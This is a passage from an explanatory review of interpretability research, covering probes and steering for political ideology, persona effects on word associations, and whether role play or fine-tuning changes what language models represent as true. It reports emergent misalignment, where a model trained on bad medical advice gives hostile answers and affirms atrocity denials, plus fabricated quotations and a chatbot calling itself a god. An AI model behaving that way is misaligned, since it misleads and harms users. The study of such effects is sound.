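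A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Suppose a model tracks which state a text is about, and most of the texts about Texas are by Republicans. A probe trained to predict the author's party could then succeed by detecting the state. Only an intervention, such as pushing the activations along the probe's direction, can distinguish this probe from one that detects party. If the probe detects the state, the push would make the model write about Texas without making it more conservative.

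Kim and colleagues added each probe's weights to the activations of the most predictive heads at every token:

new activation = old activation + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the probe's direction, σ is the usual spread of that head's activations, and α sets how strongly the model is steered and toward which political side. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated their slant. Its ratings had already been shown to agree closely with those of ten people, some from each party and some from neither. Larger values of α made the essays more conservative. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion and weaker for free speech and trust in science. When α was above 30 or below −30, the text became incoherent. Steering the later layers had almost no effect, even though many heads there still predicted ideology, so a direction that predicts ideology accurately may not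 affect the text.

Gurgurov and colleagues also used steering to shift models' political answers in several languages. However, a single left-right axis is a crude description of politics. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to learn separate directions for several political dimensions from pairs of contrasting statements.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in 190,491 tweets by members of Congress instead of in prompts with names. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on the 18th of the model's 32 layers had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet scored as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

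These two percentages measure different things, but they can be roughly compared. The average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe with that separation classifies about 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore contain clearly more information about the writer's party than the model's answers do, as one would expect if next-token training trained the model to infer who is writing but not to name the party. The probe had an advantage, however, because it was trained on labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. The probe could also score well by recognising individual members' habits, unless each member's tweets were all in the training data or all in the test data.

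Tam then pushed the model along this direction, or removed the direction from its activations, while it completed 150 prompts on contested subjects. When pushed to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with fairer coverage for every American, and when pushed to the right, with a nightmare for taxpayers. The effect was less clear on other prompts. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a quotation in which Barack Obama opposed the idea, and the rightward push produced an argument that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional, which is roughly the reverse of the parties' positions.

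Many completions also quoted real politicians, commentators or doctors saying things Tam could not trace to them. The direction seems to select a type of article as well as an opinion, and partisan articles usually quote people on their own side. The model also invented a newspaper byline after Tam had removed the direction, so steering isn't the only cause.

Removing a direction tests whether a model needs it, while pushing the model along it tests only whether the direction can affect the output. With the partisan direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, as a senator from Vermont. But it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care, and some other completions leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, that later layers may restore it, or that a lean may be spread throughout the model. The direction can influence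 what the model writes, but it is not the only source of political slant.

Tam's larger claim is that models infer a user's politics and express the same politics in their answers. Testing this would require checking, in conversations, whether the user's writing moves the activations along the direction, whether the answers change to match, and whether removing the direction stops the change.

### How a persona changes other associations

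In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that a political persona changes how a model relates other concepts to each other, rather than only moving the model along the political direction. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They then measured where each word fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "bad" and "good".

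With no persona, whether a word was nearer "liberal" or "conservative" was unrelated to how near it was to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). Less obvious associations also changed. For example, "collective" was close to "strong" and "successful" for the liberal persona but unrelated to them for the conservative one.

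To see whether these changes resemble what each side writes, the team trained older, simpler word models separately on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. For each of the 528 pairs among 33 such scales, they calculated how the two scales' relation differed from liberal to conservative text. The differences in the word models correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between personas in eight language models. One sentence in a prompt thus brought out associations similar to those in the corresponding partisan text.

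Part of the effect may come from the model preparing its reply. The team read the activations at the last token of prompts such as "what comes to mind?", where a model may already represent the approval or disapproval it is about to express. Averaging over all the tokens instead gave nearly the same pattern, but with differences about half as large. Pushing the model along one scale, such as soft to hard, also changed its ratings on others, and these side effects varied between personas largely as their associations predicted.

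### The truthful-persona hypothesis

The political persona a model adopts need not determine which statements it represents as true. Training text mixes accurate and mistaken statements without labeling them, yet simple probes can distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Writers who are right about medicine and writers who are right about history may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these writers together learns a truthful persona, which it can infer from the context and apply to subjects where it hasn't seen those writers' work.

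The main test used Alpaca, an early post-trained version of Llama, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe read the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%, above random guessing. The probe beat guessing in five of the six largest subject categories, so it wasn't relying on the subject alone.

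This result doesn't require a persona. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations may represent false assumptions in the question. A model could also represent how sure it is of an answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites later work by Moreno Cencerrado and others, who found that before models generate an answer, they represent whether it will be correct. That finding fits the confidence explanation at least as well as the persona explanation.

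Joshi's team also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 58.0% of its new answers truthful, up from 31.7%. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 6.7%, and training on ordinary question-answering data didn't raise it. The model can't have learned the test facts from the training questions, but it may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA, as Joshi's team acknowledges. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the rate only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

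To control the corpus directly, the team used an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly designated one as true and the other as false. Every equation began with the name of the agent that had written it. In one corpus, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every operator, while the others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful agents.

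Small transformers trained on the first corpus generalised as the hypothesis predicts. When an agent had been truthful about three operators, the models gave true answers for that agent on a fourth operator they had never seen it use. Models trained on the second corpus gave false answers on the fourth operator for the most truthful of the new agents, apparently because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator. Probes for truthfulness also worked better on models trained on the first kind of corpus.

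Further probes decoded the possible answers from the model's activations just before it wrote one. They recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whichever type of agent was writing. Control probes recovered the answer to an unrelated operation in less than half of cases. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the agent. So a false answer in someone's voice doesn't show that the model lacks the true one.

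In this world, "true" means only what the researchers chose it to mean, so a model could learn a group of agents with consistent errors just as easily, like Krestnikov's consistent false rules. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by Ravfogel and others that needs fewer assumptions. In artificial data, a direction for truth can emerge simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Truthful writers would produce that pattern, but so would anything else that keeps accurate statements together.

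### Role play and the representation of truth

If a model can represent a true answer while writing a false one, playing Darwin might change what it writes without changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers generated 120 false statements that it would have believed and 120 on matching topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light waves travel through an invisible aether. Both sets are false today, so a difference in how the model represents them can't come from one set being true.

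They trained a probe on 1,600 simple factual statements, half of them true. A chat's format shifts a probe's raw scores, so they rescaled the main results to make 0 the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

A prompt that described the character was enough to change the stated identity completely. Asked about matters such as its name, birthplace and occupation, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, however, prompting hardly changed what the model represented as true. They then tried three kinds of further training:

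- **Fine-tuned role play.** The model trained on 300 answers written in the character's voice.
- **Character training.** The researchers wrote a short account of the character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow set of bad examples. Here the model trained on bad medical advice, and then gave harmful or hostile answers to 6% of unrelated open questions, compared with none before.

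After the training, the team also wrote false claims into the model's replies. They recorded how often the model kept affirming a claim when told that many experts disagreed, and how often it used the claim to answer a further question.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned role play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
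| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuned role play, false statements that the persona believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements it also accepted. The model stood by the true statements 65% of the time, so politeness alone doesn't explain why it so readily gave up the false ones, often while still speaking as the character.

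The three shifts aren't strictly comparable. Those for the historical personas concern beliefs of their time, while the one for emergent misalignment concerns denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. A claim that Hitler was a visionary leader is partly a value judgement, so the probe may have registered approval as well as factual belief. The paper also reports the +0.12 elsewhere as the shift relative to the matched statements, read at layer 30. At layer 56, which the team used for emergent misalignment, it is +0.20. The order stays the same, but the gap between character training and emergent misalignment is smaller than it appears in the table.

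### What role play does change

Role play does have some effect on how the model represents truth. Under every method, the probe's scores fell less for statements the persona believed than for the matched ones. With a prompted persona, raw scores at layer 30 fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the persona would have rejected, but by only 0.91 for those it would have believed. Scores for simple truths fell even more, by 2.38, so the general drop can't be a judgement about truth. The difference between the two kinds of falsehood is more informative, and at layer 56 it was positive for all 15 personas.

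These raw differences can't be compared with the shifts in the table, which use a different scale. For fine-tuned role play on Llama at layer 30, the difference was about 8% of the distance between true and false statements about the period. That is small, but it is in the same direction for 14 of the 15 personas, so it is unlikely to be noise.

Much of this effect may come from the character's historical period rather than the specific person. In one version of the test, the prompt gave 32 biographical facts instead of the character's name. On Llama, the right character's facts produced a difference of 0.88, facts drawn from the other personas 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts 0.33. A model that treats a prompt as evidence about whoever wrote it might produce this pattern, since a mixture of facts about Darwin, Curie and Herodotus still suggests someone from the past. On the smaller Qwen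 model, only the right character's facts produced a positive difference.

Emergent misalignment affected topics far from its training data. The training examples contained medical advice, but the largest shifts were on historical atrocities, and neutral statements hardly shifted. A model trained on insecure code showed the same pattern. Training models to play characters, using the same method and number of examples, produced smaller shifts, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

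The evidence for such a difference in kind is weaker than the evidence for a difference in degree. The paper reports that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction itself, leaving a similarity of 0.58 between the old and new directions, where 1 would mean no rotation. But character training rotated it further, to a similarity of 0.40, and made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Sufficiently thorough training in a role may therefore have much the same effect as emergent misalignment, which the paper treats as different in kind.

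### Contested claims and long conversations

Two other studies found that a prompt alone can greatly change a truth probe's readings. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles and applied them to 360 statements on subjects such as election fraud and climate change. For claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona in the prompt, 98% with a liberal persona, and well below 50% with a conservative one. On ordinary facts, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88%.

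Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. A probe trained to detect factual answers then classified wrong answers to basic science questions as factual. It had evidently learned to detect the answer that was appropriate in context, which is normally the true one. The team therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify factual answers correctly in both settings.

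Even the improved probe reversed in longer conversations. When the team replayed a role-playing conversation in which a chatbot praised the power of chakras and came to describe itself as a god, the probe rated false answers about those subjects as factual, while scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The reversal didn't require Gemma to produce the claims, since another model had written the conversation. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

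The studies differ in the claims they tested and in where they read the activations:

| Study | Persona | Statements | Where the probe read | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon | Historical figures | Beliefs now known to be false | End of the statement | Small |
| Kozlowski | US liberals and conservatives | Contested political claims | Just before the reply | Large |
| Lampinen | Roles developed in conversation | Claims about the conversation's subject | The model's "yes" or "no" | Reversal |

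Just before a reply, the activations may reflect what the model is about to say, so a persona could change measurements taken there without changing the model's judgement about the facts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon's team repeated their analysis with the statements in the model's own turn and found no significant change.

The kind of claim probably matters too. If a persona subtracts 2 from the log-odds that a claim is true, a probability of 86% falls to 45%, but one of 99.9% falls only to 99.3%. The same shift could therefore reverse the readings on election fraud and barely change the accuracy on geography. This could explain Kozlowski's results but not Lampinen's. Lampinen's team scored answers in log-odds, where an equal shift would look equal on both kinds of question, and still found that the conversation affected answers on its own subject much more than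 answers on general science.

### Truth or text that is likely

Researchers train truth probes on statements about ordinary facts, where the true statement is usually also the one a writer is likely to make. The probe could therefore have learned to detect either truth or likelihood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

Their own data count against the simplest version of this objection, that the probe measures how often text makes a claim. Old books state that light travels through an aether, while hardly anyone has written the invented falsehoods that Darwin would have rejected. The old beliefs should therefore score higher, but with no persona the two sets scored almost the same. The probe doesn't simply measure what is likely in the present context either. Prompting the model to speak as Darwin makes his beliefs much more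 likely to follow, yet their scores stayed far from those of true statements. A separate probe told the two sets of falsehoods apart with 95% accuracy, and its direction was unrelated to the truth probe's direction. So the model appears to represent what a persona would endorse separately from whatever the truth probe measures.

A subtler version survives. The probe may track what reliable modern writers would say, which is close to the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed. The aether would then score low because modern reference works reject it, whatever Darwin says. Lampinen's reversals would fit if a long conversation can change which writers the model treats as reliable. To separate the possibilities, researchers need statements on which they disagree:

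| Statement and context | If the probe tracks truth | If it tracks text likely in this context | If it tracks reliable writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aether carries light, in a reply by Darwin | Low | High | Low |
| A popular myth, on a forum that repeats it | Low | High | Low |
| An error that every reference work repeats | Low | High | High |

The last row is decisive, and testing it probably requires an artificial corpus. Every encyclopedia in the corpus could call one mountain the highest, while survey records elsewhere in it give a greater height for another. Researchers would first check that the model can compare the two heights when asked, then test a probe trained on other subjects. If the probe rated the encyclopedias' claim as false, it would be tracking something closer to truth than to the consensus of reliable sources.

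Steering could add a causal test. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and others, who made models more truthful by pushing them along such a direction. That shows the direction affects answers, but pushing a model towards reliable writers would also make its answers to ordinary questions more truthful. The two pushes would have different effects on a model trained on the artificial corpus. If asked which mountain a climber should choose to stand at the highest point, the model should name the one with the greater surveyed height when pushed towards truth, and the one the encyclopedias give when pushed towards reliable writers.
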